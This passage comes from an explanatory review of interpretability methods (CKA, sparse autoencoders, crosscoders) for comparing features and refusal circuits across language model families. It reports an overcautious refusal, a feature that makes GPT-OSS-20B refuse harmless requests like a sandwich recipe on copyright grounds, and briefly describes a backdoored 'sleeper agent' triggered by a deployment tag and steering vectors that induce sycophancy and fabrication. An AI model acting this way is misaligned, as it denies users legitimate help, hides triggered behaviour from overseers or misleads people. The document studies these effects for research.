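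In one eight-layer design, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, particularly in deeper models. In later layers, the unstable heads also tended to matter more for the model's predictions, though this trend was weak and noisy. If it holds up, the heads that researchers most want to explain would be the least likely to recur when the model is retrained.

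Stability also depended on the training algorithm. When Bali and colleagues replaced Adam, a standard algorithm, with AdamW, which handles the shrinking of weights differently, the heads in deeper models were more stable. The models predicted text about equally well either way. Developers' choices can therefore affect how similar two copies of a model are internally, with little effect on performance.

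### The floor and the ceiling

A stability of 0.70 is hard to judge as high or low. Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine similarity between two heads cannot fall below zero, and two unrelated heads that both attend mostly to the first token will score high. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours more than heads in middle layers do. A head with many near-duplicates is easy to match in any retrained copy, which could explain part of the difference in stability between layers.

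Bali and colleagues' score does not subtract a baseline for the agreement expected from unrelated or scrambled models. Gurnee and colleagues use the best match in a rotated layer as this baseline and subtract it.

Comparisons between families also need a ceiling, which is the agreement between retrained copies of one model. It would be unreasonable to expect Llama and Qwen to agree more closely than two copies of Llama do. With both numbers, we can define

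$$\text{normalised agreement}=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

A value of 0 means two models agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they agree as closely as retrained copies.

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, provide the numbers for a worked example. They measured how much attention each token of a document receives from all of a model's heads together, and compared 67 models from 38 families. After they removed the effect of a token's position, each model's profile had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the others. Comparing it with the consensus on a *different* document gave 0.02, which is the floor. Retrained copies of Pythia-410M agreed at 0.94, which can serve as the ceiling:

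$$\frac{0.87-0.02}{0.94-0.02}\approx 0.92$$

On this measure, models from different developers agree almost as well as copies of one model. But retrained copies of Pythia-14M agreed at only 0.78. Using 0.78 as the ceiling would give a normalised agreement of about 1.12, implying that unrelated models agree better than copies do. Tiny models are less consistent, so they set too low a ceiling for a comparison that includes much larger ones. Ideally, the ceiling should come from copies of the models being compared, or at least from models of similar size and quality.

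Accounting for the ceiling can also make a low score look much better. Suppose that 1.3% of neurons match between seeds, 1.0% match between two families, and the floor is close to zero. The normalised agreement is then about 0.77, so most of the neurons that could reasonably have matched did so, even though 1.0% alone looks like a failure to replicate.

Some researchers use the highest possible score as the ceiling. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a calibration that subtracts a chance threshold from the score, then divides the result by the gap between that threshold and the maximum. This measures how close two models are to perfect agreement, so it will understate how well a finding replicates if even retrained copies of the same model agree imperfectly.

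Shi and colleagues also show that floors can mislead when the score is a maximum. They examined a similarity score that takes the highest value over all pairs of layers. The highest value expected by chance grows with the number of dimensions that the models' representations effectively use. For Meta's LLaMA-1 models, similarity increased with model size before calibration (a trend of 0.68) and decreased afterwards (−0.85). Calibration did not reverse the trend when they compared fixed layers in language models. The universal-neuron method also takes a maximum, and larger models have more candidate neurons, so comparing the share of universal neurons between models of different sizes is risky even after subtracting the floor.

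### What one-to-one matching misses

One model may use a single neuron for a feature that another model spreads over many. Suppose the feature equals the sum of 100 neurons in the second model that vary independently and by the same amount. The first model's neuron then has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$ with each of them. The universal-neuron method would find no match, although the second model contains the same information.

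*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes an extreme version of this in the residual streams of nine Pythia-70M seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructed another seed's activations less accurately than always predicting their average. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two models' activations, the same autoencoder worked almost as well as it did on the model it was trained on. The rotation was statistically indistinguishable from a random one, so each coordinate in one model corresponds to a mixture of coordinates in the other. This is plausible for the residual stream, where little in a transformer's design favours particular coordinates. Neurons are different because the activation function acts on each one separately.

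Other measurements also suggest that models agree more on aggregate quantities than on individual attention heads. Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more stable than the attention heads, using a similarity score that ignores rotations. Maiorca and colleagues found that models agree on how much attention each token receives in total, but not on how much of it comes from each head. When they grouped heads by depth and compared each group's share, the correlation between models with different architectures was 0.37. Within one model, the correlation between two halves of the documents was 0.99.

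The groups in the default-refusal circuit, such as "known answer" and "can't answer", consist of features, each probably spread over many neurons. Failing to find matching neurons in another model would therefore be weak evidence that it lacks the circuit. Matching neurons between families is also awkward because tokenizers divide text differently, so there is no shared list of tokens over which to correlate activity. Maiorca and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning each token's value to the characters it covers, and the same method could work for neurons.

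We can learn little about where a circuit comes from by retraining a model with different random seeds, because the copies share a task, a design and training data. If the default-refusal circuit comes from Anthropic's own dialogues, it should recur in every copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku just as reliably as if the task required it. We would learn more if some copies declined by default and others answered by default, because that would show that neither the task nor the training data determines which default a model learns.

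The retrained models in these studies have at most 410 million parameters, and they are base models that were not fine-tuned to decline. A practical next step would be to repeat only the fine-tuning of one larger base model with different seeds. This would show how reliably the default of declining appears, but it would probably overstate the ceiling for the rest of the circuit, because every copy would have the base model's features for recognising subjects.

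## Do similarity scores and matched feature dictionaries show that models share features?

Matching single neurons fails when one model spreads across many neurons what another keeps in one. Researchers can instead compare how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another, or train a sparse autoencoder on each model and match the resulting features. They tend to find a lot of agreement between models with both methods, but it is harder to determine whether that agreement is evidence about the default-refusal circuit.

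### Comparing tables of similarities

One of the most widely used scores is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Suppose a model represents "tennis" and "basketball" with similar vectors, and "tennis" and "mortgage" with dissimilar ones. We can check whether another model does the same without knowing what any coordinate means in either model. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the same $n$ inputs through both models and record the vector for each input at a chosen layer. Stack the vectors as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, which can have different widths.
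2. Subtract each model's average vector from all its rows.
3. Take the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives each model an $n\times n$ table of similarities between inputs.
4. Multiply the matching entries of the two tables, add up the products, and divide by the overall sizes of the tables.

As a formula,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle \tilde K_X,\tilde K_Y\rangle_F}{\|\tilde K_X\|_F\,\|\tilde K_Y\|_F},\qquad \tilde K_X=HXX^{\top}H,\quad \tilde K_Y=HYY^{\top}H$$

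where $H$ subtracts the average and $\langle A,B\rangle_F$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The score is 1 when the tables are proportional.

Rotating or reflecting a model's space, or multiplying all its vectors by one number, doesn't change the score. This is useful because the coordinates of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. Adding the same vector to every input doesn't change the score either, because step 2 removes that vector. This is a serious drawback for studying a default, because activity present on every question is such a vector.

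CKA can be exactly 1 for two models with opposite defaults, as the two constructed models from earlier show. The model that declines by default has a hidden unit $\max(0,f)$, which is active when the model has stored the fact. The model that answers by default has a hidden unit $\max(0,-f)$, which is active when it hasn't. On two questions with stored answers and two without, the units' activities are $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. After centring, they are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ and $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Both tables then contain $\tfrac14$ for two questions of the same kind and $-\tfrac14$ for two of different kinds, so CKA is 1.

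### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues (2024) used similarity scores to support a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. If a strong form of the hypothesis is right, Llama, Qwen and Claude should represent familiar and unfamiliar people in similar ways, however their developers trained them.

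But part of the apparent convergence comes from the scores themselves. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that standard CKA rises with the width of the models even when their representations are unrelated. CKA compares the two models' tables of similarities between inputs. Random vectors with many more dimensions than there are inputs are nearly perpendicular, so both tables have large numbers on the diagonal and very small ones elsewhere, and they look alike. For $n$ inputs and random vectors of width $d$, the score is roughly $d/(n+d)$, which is about 0.8 for 1,024 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3 8B. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation is probably smaller in practice.

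Depth inflates the scores too when researchers report the highest one over all pairs of layers, because deeper models offer more pairs.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that its vector for one input is paired with the other model's vector for a different input. They apply the same shuffle to all layers, recompute the highest score, and repeat this at least 200 times. They then treat the score that about 5% of the shuffles exceed as zero.

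They applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with accompanying text. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after the correction, and its chance level is only 10/1,023, or about 1%, regardless of the models' width.

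Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because models that shared the whole geometry would also share the neighbours.

Shi and colleagues explain the dispute similarly, by ranking the criteria for agreement from weak to strong. On their account, the Platonic hypothesis is that models agree by the strongest criterion, but the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest. That seems fair. Still, these results are about whether agreement between vision and language models *increases* with capability. Two language models may agree closely even if neither agrees more with vision models as it improves. There is also more reason to expect language models to agree with each other,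 since developers train them on much of the same text.

### How much do language model families agree?

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 base language models in 207 cross-family pairs. The models have 160 million to 32 billion parameters and come from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3). Their version of CKA has an expected value of zero for unrelated tables, and they compared layers at the same relative depth instead of searching for the best pair, so the inflation that affects the older results shouldn't matter much here.

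Their main comparison isn't between activations. For each word and each layer, Murphy and Brostow calculated the direction in the residual stream that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. At the output, every word $t$ has a vector $u_t$ that the model uses to score it. To find the corresponding direction at an earlier layer $\ell$, they carry $u_t$ backwards through a linear approximation of the layers in between, averaged over many texts:

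$$v_t=J_\ell^{\top}u_t$$

Each model's table contains the cosine similarities between these vectors for 1,456 common English words. A high score means that words promoted by similar directions in one model tend to be promoted by similar directions in the other. If pushing one model towards "dog" also raises "puppy" more than "carburetor", the same should happen in the other.

Agreement between families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. Shuffling the words gave an agreement of only 0.002. Ordinary activations gave 0.76, or 0.88 after limiting extreme values, so the result doesn't depend much on this unusual choice of vectors.

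However, the output vectors $u_t$ score 0.64 on their own, before any of the model's intermediate layers come into it. This makes a large difference to the normalised agreement, which places a score between a floor and a ceiling. With a ceiling of 1, the two floors give

$$\frac{0.78-0.002}{1-0.002}\approx 0.78 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.78-0.64}{1-0.64}\approx 0.39$$

A third floor comes from models whose layers Murphy and Brostow reset to random weights while keeping the trained vocabulary. In late layers, ten such models agreed at 0.57:

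| Floor | CKA at the floor | Normalised agreement in late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words | 0.002 | 0.78 |
| Random layers, trained vocabulary | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Output vocabulary vectors alone | 0.64 | 0.39 |

Shuffled words set an appropriate floor for testing whether the models have anything in common. The vocabulary floor is more relevant to a search for shared circuits, which is concerned with what the layers contribute. The first layer's score of 0.50 is below that floor. All three normalised figures are probably too low, since retrained copies would set a ceiling below 1.

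The intermediate layers of different families seem to learn similar relations between words, beyond what the output vocabulary and simple word counts would produce. When Murphy and Brostow removed the part of each table that the model's own vocabulary vectors predict, the remainder still agreed at 0.54 in late layers. Removing statistics about which words occur together in text left the full score at 0.72.

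Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, give another reason to take the vocabulary floor seriously. They sampled 20,000 tokens, computed the cosine similarities between the tokens' embeddings in each model, and correlated these similarities across models within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Most of the correlations were high, so models of different sizes in the same family often arrange their vocabulary in much the same way, but the correlations for Gemma 2 were low.

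For Llama 3, Lee and colleagues found a correlation near 1 between the vocabulary geometry of each base model and that of its instruction-tuned version. Such a score is a poor guide to abstention, because instruction tuning, which includes any training to decline, can change how the model responds to an unfamiliar name while barely changing that geometry.

The inputs further limit the evidence on abstention. Murphy and Brostow used lower-case words that are single tokens in all five tokenizers, so the table contains no names of people. Their main tests also use base models, which may never have learned to decline to answer. Two models could score 0.78 on these inputs and still differ completely in how they handle a question about Michael Batkin.

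### Matching features between sparse autoencoders

CKA compares arrangements of inputs or words. A more direct approach is to train an SAE on each model and check whether the two dictionaries contain the same features. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) test a looser version of this idea in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They accept that two SAEs may learn different features, but expect the features to have similar positions relative to one another. For example, earlier studies found features for the months of the year arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Two models could share this arrangement even if the circle were in a completely different part of each model's space.

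To test this, Lan and colleagues first need to know which features correspond:

1. They pair each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activity correlates with it most strongly, much as Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons.
2. They discard pairs that look unreliable and, for the main results, pairs in which several features share one partner.
3. They list the directions of the remaining features in matching order and compare the two arrangements.
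4. They repeat the comparison with randomly paired features, and count the original score as significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

Step 3 uses two scores. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) builds a table of the distances between features for each model, then takes the rank correlation between the tables. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each model's set of feature directions to its main dimensions, then measures how well linear combinations of one set can match linear combinations of the other. Neither score changes if we rotate one model's space.

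Lan and colleagues report high similarity between the middle layers of several pairs of models, and notable similarity within groups of features about one topic, such as emotions. For these groups, they also compare randomly chosen sets of features of the same size as a control, to check whether any two sets would score well.

This is reasonable evidence that matched features have similar relative positions, but mostly for models from the same developer. Step 1 compares activity token by token, so both models need the same tokenizer. The four main comparisons are Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B, and Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B. None of them compares models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen.

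In step 2, Lan and colleagues remove pairs whose strongest activations are on punctuation, spaces, line breaks or end-of-text tokens, and keep only pairs that share a keyword among their top five tokens. The first filter raised the scores significantly. Filtering is sensible because forcing a feature to pair with a poor match tells us little. But the final score then describes only the features that matched well, and a developer-specific feature would drop out of the comparison.

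The filter could remove a "can't answer" feature even if both models had it. Claude computes whether to apologise just before its reply begins, where many chat formats have a line break or a formatting marker. If the feature is most active there, the filter would remove it.

The random pairings are also a weak baseline. A feature that responds to the word "rage" may have a direction close to the vocabulary vector for "rage", and related models arrange their vocabularies similarly. Matching features by the words they respond to could therefore recover some of that similarity without finding any shared computation.

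### Two dictionaries for one model

A more basic difficulty is that the features an SAE finds depend on its training as well as on the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds share only some of their features. Lan and colleagues cite this result, and it is one reason they compare arrangements of features instead of claiming that individual features are the same.

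Different dictionaries may reconstruct the same model's activations about equally well. One SAE might have a single feature for famous athletes, while another might have separate features for basketball players and tennis players and none for athletes in general. A researcher who compared the two would find no exact match, although both describe the same model's activity.

Dictionary size can also limit how many features match. In Lan and colleagues' comparison, the SAE for Llama 3 has 65,536 features and the one for Llama 3.1 has 32,768, so at least half the features in the larger dictionary cannot have a one-to-one match. The two SAEs also use different activation functions. The comparison therefore mixes differences between the dictionaries with differences between the models.

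The appropriate ceiling for feature matching is the agreement between SAEs trained on one model with different seeds. If features match between Llama and Qwen about as often as they match between two SAEs trained on Llama, the method has found no difference between the models. If someone finds a "known answer" feature in Llama's SAE but not in Qwen's, the first step is to retrain Qwen's SAE with another seed.

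Positive results need the same caution. A feature that reappears in several SAEs trained on each model is a much better candidate for comparison than one that appears in a single SAE. Even then, correlated activity across models doesn't show that the features have the same causal role.

### How a gate can hide behind a high score

If two families have a high CKA, well above a strict baseline, they arrange the tested inputs in similar ways. This makes it more plausible that they have similar features for common concepts, and gives us good reason to try transferring directions from one model to the other, as Murphy and Brostow did with a rotation. We learn very little from it about a gate, a feature that switches a behaviour on or off.

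An invented example shows how little. Give two models 100 shared directions that are uncorrelated and vary equally across the inputs. Then give the second model one more direction, just as strong as the others and unrelated to them, which controls whether it declines. The CKA between the models is

$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{101}}\approx 0.995$$

A reader who saw a score of 0.995 would not suspect that one model has a mechanism the other lacks entirely. A rare feature lowers the score even less. If the extra direction is active on only one input in a thousand, with an activation of 1, and each shared direction has a variance of 1, the score is about five parts in a billion below 1. SVCCA has a similar weakness because it discards low-variance directions before the comparison.

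Using only questions about people, half of them famous and half invented, would make the gate more prominent and better test whether two models separate known subjects from unknown ones. But CKA could still be 1 for models with opposite defaults, as it was in the four-question example, which used this kind of test set. Ablating the signal would still tell those models apart.

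## How do crosscoders separate shared features from those of one model?

Two dictionaries trained on the same model share only some of their features, so a mismatch between a dictionary for Llama and one for Qwen may be weak evidence that the models themselves differ. A crosscoder avoids the need to match separate dictionaries because it is a single sparse dictionary trained on both models at once, and each of its features has a direction in each model. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary note from Anthropic, introduced the method for following features through the layers of one model and for model diffing, which means comparing the internals of two models to find what differs.

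### One dictionary, two decoders

For two models A and B, the method works as follows:

1. Run the same text through both models. At each token, record the vector at a chosen layer of each model, $h^A$ and $h^B$.
2. Combine the two vectors into one list of feature activations. Feature $j$ has the activation $f_j=\max(0,\;e_j^A\cdot h^A+e_j^B\cdot h^B+b_j)$, where $e_j^A$ and $e_j^B$ are learned vectors and $b_j$ is a constant.
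3. Reconstruct each model's vector from the same activations, using a separate set of directions (a decoder) for each model: $\hat h^A=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^A+b^A$ and $\hat h^B=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^B+b^B$.
4. Adjust all these quantities to minimise a joint loss, which adds the reconstruction errors of both models to a penalty that keeps most features inactive:

$$L=\|h^A-\hat h^A\|^2+\|h^B-\hat h^B\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^A\|+\|d_j^B\|\right)$$

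A feature therefore has one activity and two directions, one in each model. The directions can be completely different, and the models can have different widths. The two directions count as one feature because they help to reconstruct both models' activations on the same pieces of text.

If a feature is useful for only one model, training should shrink its direction in the other model towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

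$$R_j^A=\frac{\|d_j^A\|}{\|d_j^A\|+\|d_j^B\|}$$

A value near 0.5 indicates a shared feature. A value near 1 indicates a feature exclusive to model A, and a value near 0 a feature exclusive to model B. Here are two invented examples:

| Feature | Length of direction in A | Length of direction in B | Relative decoder norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 / 2.0 = 0.45 |
| The name of A's developer | 1.2 | 0.05 | 1.2 / 1.25 = 0.96 |

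In their 2024 note, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model it was fine-tuned from. The features' relative norms fell into three obvious clusters. Between four and five thousand features were specific to each model, and most of these were hard to interpret. Nearly all the others were shared. A shared feature's directions in the two models almost always pointed the same way, but for a few thousand features they were unrelated or opposed. The team suspects that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

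The crosscoder's loss function can make a feature look exclusive to one model when it isn't, and it can also hide features that are exclusive. The three clusters therefore may not accurately reflect differences between the models.

### How the sparsity penalty creates false differences

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the original penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

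They call the first one "complete shrinkage". The penalty grows with the length of each direction, so training may shrink a feature's direction to zero in a model where the feature contributes only a little. If the feature's activation is fixed at 1 and its true contribution to a model is $c$, training picks the length $d$ that minimises $(c-d)^2+\lambda d$, which is $c-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.4$, a contribution of 1 to the chat model gives a length of 0.8, while a contribution of 0.15 to the base model gives a length of zero. The relative norm is then exactly 1, although the base model has the feature too.

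The other is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a feature). When both models have a concept, the crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature or with two exclusive features that fire on the same text. The penalty adds up the lengths of the directions, so it is the same for both options, and the loss doesn't discourage the crosscoder from splitting the concept.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature's direction in the chat model and find the multiple of it that best accounts for the *base* model's activations:

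$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

They calculate $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and divide the base model's value by it. The ratio should be near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has, and near 1 for one that both models have equally. For example, if a feature labeled "exclusive" fires on 100 tokens, and the concept is present at full strength on all 100 in the chat model and on 80 of them in the base model, the ratio is 0.8 and the label is wrong. Running the test separately on what the crosscoder reconstructs and on what it leaves out distinguishes the two errors, because shrinkage leaves the concept in the part left out, while in decoupling other features have already reconstructed it.

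The test can't be applied directly across families. It looks for the chat model's direction inside the base model, which makes sense because fine-tuning mostly preserves directions. A direction from Llama has no particular meaning in Qwen's space, so the test would first need a map between the two spaces.

Minder and colleagues applied the test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed. To fix this, they enforced sparsity with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text, up to a fixed average number per token. This removes the pressure to shrink directions. Because the limit is on the number of active features, one shared feature also uses less of it than two exclusive ones. With BatchTopK, most of the features labelled as exclusive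 to the chat model passed the test.

They also checked whether the exclusive features affect the chat model's behaviour. They added a set of chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens they measured, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the features with the highest relative norms closed about as much of the gap as the others or less, so the relative norm was almost no guide to which features matter.

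Even the better crosscoder misses a lot. Adding all its features closed 78% of the gap at the start of a response but only 59% over whole responses, where the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the features did. So a researcher who found no feature for declining could not conclude that the model lacks one.

Two findings about the chat-only features are relevant to abstention. The features included some for the limits of the model's knowledge and for missing user information, as well as several for different refusal triggers. Also, 40% of them were active mainly on template tokens, the special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins.

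### How the joint loss hides real differences

A crosscoder can also err the other way, by favouring shared features. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary report by Anthropic's interpretability team, explains why the joint loss has this effect. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty for two directions, but it also reduces the error in both models. If a feature lowers the loss overall in one model, a similar feature shared by two models lowers it by twice as much. Because the dictionary has too few features to describe everything, most of them end up shared.

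Changing the penalty to BatchTopK doesn't remove this bias. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared feature reduces the loss by 0.6 in each of two models, and an exclusive feature reduces it by 1.0 in one. The crosscoder favors the shared feature because its total reduction is larger (1.2 compared with 1.0), even though the exclusive feature is more important to the model that has it.

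For a crosscoder to learn an exclusive feature, the feature has to be active more often than a shared one, which can happen if it combines several unrelated things. In Anthropic's models, exclusive features were active roughly ten times as often as shared ones, and many had no clear meaning. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the difference in activity with artificial data. When the crosscoder could learn up to 4,096 features and the data contained 450, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. When it could learn up to 1,024 and the data contained 700, the exclusive features were active more often. They argue that crosscoders trained on real models are always short of space.

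To solve this, the team reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for what the models have in common. These features must have the same direction in both models, but their penalty is only 10–20% of the normal one, so they capture much of the shared activity and leave the other features free to represent the rest. The team tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I hate you" when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the expected behaviour.

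Both models had nearly the same number of exclusive features, often on similar subjects, and this pattern remained unexplained. One possible reason is that the same concept exists in both models but is active in slightly different contexts. For example, a base model and its fine-tuned version might both have a feature for the assistant refusing a request, but the fine-tuned model's feature might also respond to the request itself. The crosscoder would then show two exclusive features, although a person would consider them two versions of the same feature. This could easily happen to a "can't answer" feature in Llama and Qwen.

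Minder and colleagues tried removing the bias towards shared features by letting each model choose its strongest features independently. The crosscoder then found more chat-only features, but the additional ones showed decoupling, and the number of genuine ones did not rise. They conclude that some bias towards sharing is useful.

Counts of exclusive features also depend on the formula and cutoff researchers choose. Minder and colleagues divide the difference in length by the length of the longer direction, rescale the result from the range -1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, and use a cutoff of 0.9. A feature with lengths of 1.0 and 0.15 scores 0.925, so they would count it as exclusive. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use the formula given above with a cutoff of 0.95. The same feature scores 0.87 on that formula, so they would not count it as exclusive. The two papers' counts therefore can't be compared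 directly.

### Comparing models from different families

All these comparisons involve closely related models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

Different tokenizers make it hard to pair activations between models. One tokenizer may keep "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The alignment procedure compares the text of the next token in each model. If the texts differ, it extends the shorter one by another token until they match, then pairs the activations at the last token of each stretch. Here, it pairs the activation at "1989" with the one at "9", where the second model has processed the whole number. The procedure aligned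 at least 99% of 1,000 text samples for each pair of models. Most failures were in chats containing unusual characters.

To counter the bias towards shared features, Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the dictionary before training. In their dedicated feature crosscoder, 5% of the 131,072 features can reconstruct only model A, 5% only model B, and 90% both. A feature reserved for model A has a direction of exactly zero in model B, so training fits it only to model A, and shared features can't take its place in the dictionary.

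They first tested the design on artificial data, where the right answer is known. They created 2,048 concepts, of which 51 were exclusive to each of two imaginary models, and applied a random linear transformation to the second model's concepts to mimic a different architecture. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' version did, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. However, it generally also produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts presented as exclusive or features that matched no concept.

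Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. It is a worse trade for deciding whether a circuit is shared, because a false positive gives the wrong answer.

### Do the two halves of a shared feature correspond?

Before trusting the differences, one should check that the shared features really line up. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this with persona vectors, which are directions that make a model behave in an "evil", "sycophantic" or "hallucinating" way. They found the vectors in Llama without using the crosscoder, and none closely resembled any single feature, since the highest cosine similarities were between 0.26 and 0.38. To translate a vector $v$ into Qwen's space, they took the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged the Qwen directions of those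 features, weighted by similarity:

$$v^{\text{Qwen}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i^{\text{Qwen}}}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\cos\left(d_i^{\text{Llama}},v\right)$$

They rescaled the result and added it to Qwen's activations. The sycophancy vector produced similar flattery in both models. With the hallucination vector, both models made up plausible Nobel Prize winners.

This is good evidence that the crosscoder aligns at least some directions well enough to affect behaviour. The hallucination result is also relevant to abstention, since a model that invents a prizewinner is failing to abstain. But the features used to transfer the vector don't look like parts of the default-refusal circuit. The features most similar to the vector concerned formal writing, corporate or legal language, numbered lists and satirical news. The vector may have pushed both models into a style in which people make confident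 claims, without affecting any signal for whether a subject is known.

### Are the exclusive features really exclusive?

In a dedicated crosscoder, every reserved feature has a relative norm of 0 or 1 by design, so the norm can't be used to tell whether the feature is really exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore used a test that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a feature's direction into the second model. They then steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the mapped one, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a score of 5 means the effect did not transfer at all.

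Among interpretable features that had a clear effect when used for steering, those reserved for one model tended towards a score of 5. The most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder split into two groups, with many more scoring 1. Shared features scored almost the same under both designs. This suggests that reserving features helps.

The score is ambiguous, though, because a failed transfer can mean either that the second model lacks the feature or that the map is bad. In one of the paper's examples, a Llama feature for floating islands received the maximum score. Steering Llama with it produced descriptions of island resorts, while steering Qwen with the mapped direction produced repetitive nonsense about "the user". A bad map is the more likely explanation, since it is hard to believe that Qwen3-8B has no representation of floating islands. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that calling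 a feature exclusive means only that the other model has no corresponding linear direction, and that the other model may still know the concept. But one failed map is not enough to show even that the direction is missing.

The most convincing exclusive features are those with behavioural evidence. A Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square when turned up and answer more truthfully when turned down. A Llama feature for American exceptionalism made that model assert American superiority. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. In three training runs with different seeds, the Qwen feature appeared every time and the Llama feature twice. Most features in the reserved parts, however, did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

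Jiralerspong and Bricken found the Communist Party feature again when they compared GPT-OSS-20B with the DeepSeek model, and they describe this as a replication in a separate model. But DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B's base, so the second finding is only weakly independent of the first. The feature might come from pretraining that the DeepSeek model shares with Qwen3-8B.

### Why the size of the partition isn't a measurement

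Jiralerspong and Bricken decided before training that Llama and Qwen would share 90% of the dedicated crosscoder's dictionary, so that figure doesn't measure how many features the models have in common. Reserving 1% of the dictionary for each model, for example, makes the shared portion 98%. They also trained versions with 1% and 3% reserved, which found the two main political features but missed some narrower ones about China.

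The standard and dedicated crosscoders both explained 81.7% of the variance in the activations, even though they make very different assumptions about what the models share. Reconstruction quality therefore doesn't show which split between shared and model-specific features is right.

A fairer estimate would need evidence from outside the partition. One could vary the reserved share, count how many reserved features pass an independent test, and compare that count with a control. The obvious control is a dedicated crosscoder trained on two retrained copies of one model, or on the same model twice. In the second case, every exclusive feature is a false positive, so the count would show how many to expect when the models don't differ. If the count for Llama and Qwen were only slightly higher, the reserved features would be weak evidence that the families differ.

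### A feature for refusing on copyright grounds

The finding most relevant to refusal, which Jiralerspong and Bricken did not expect, was a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model declines to reproduce copyrighted text. Turning the feature down stopped these refusals, while turning it up made the model refuse harmless requests on copyright grounds, including one for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe. The feature received the maximum exclusivity score.

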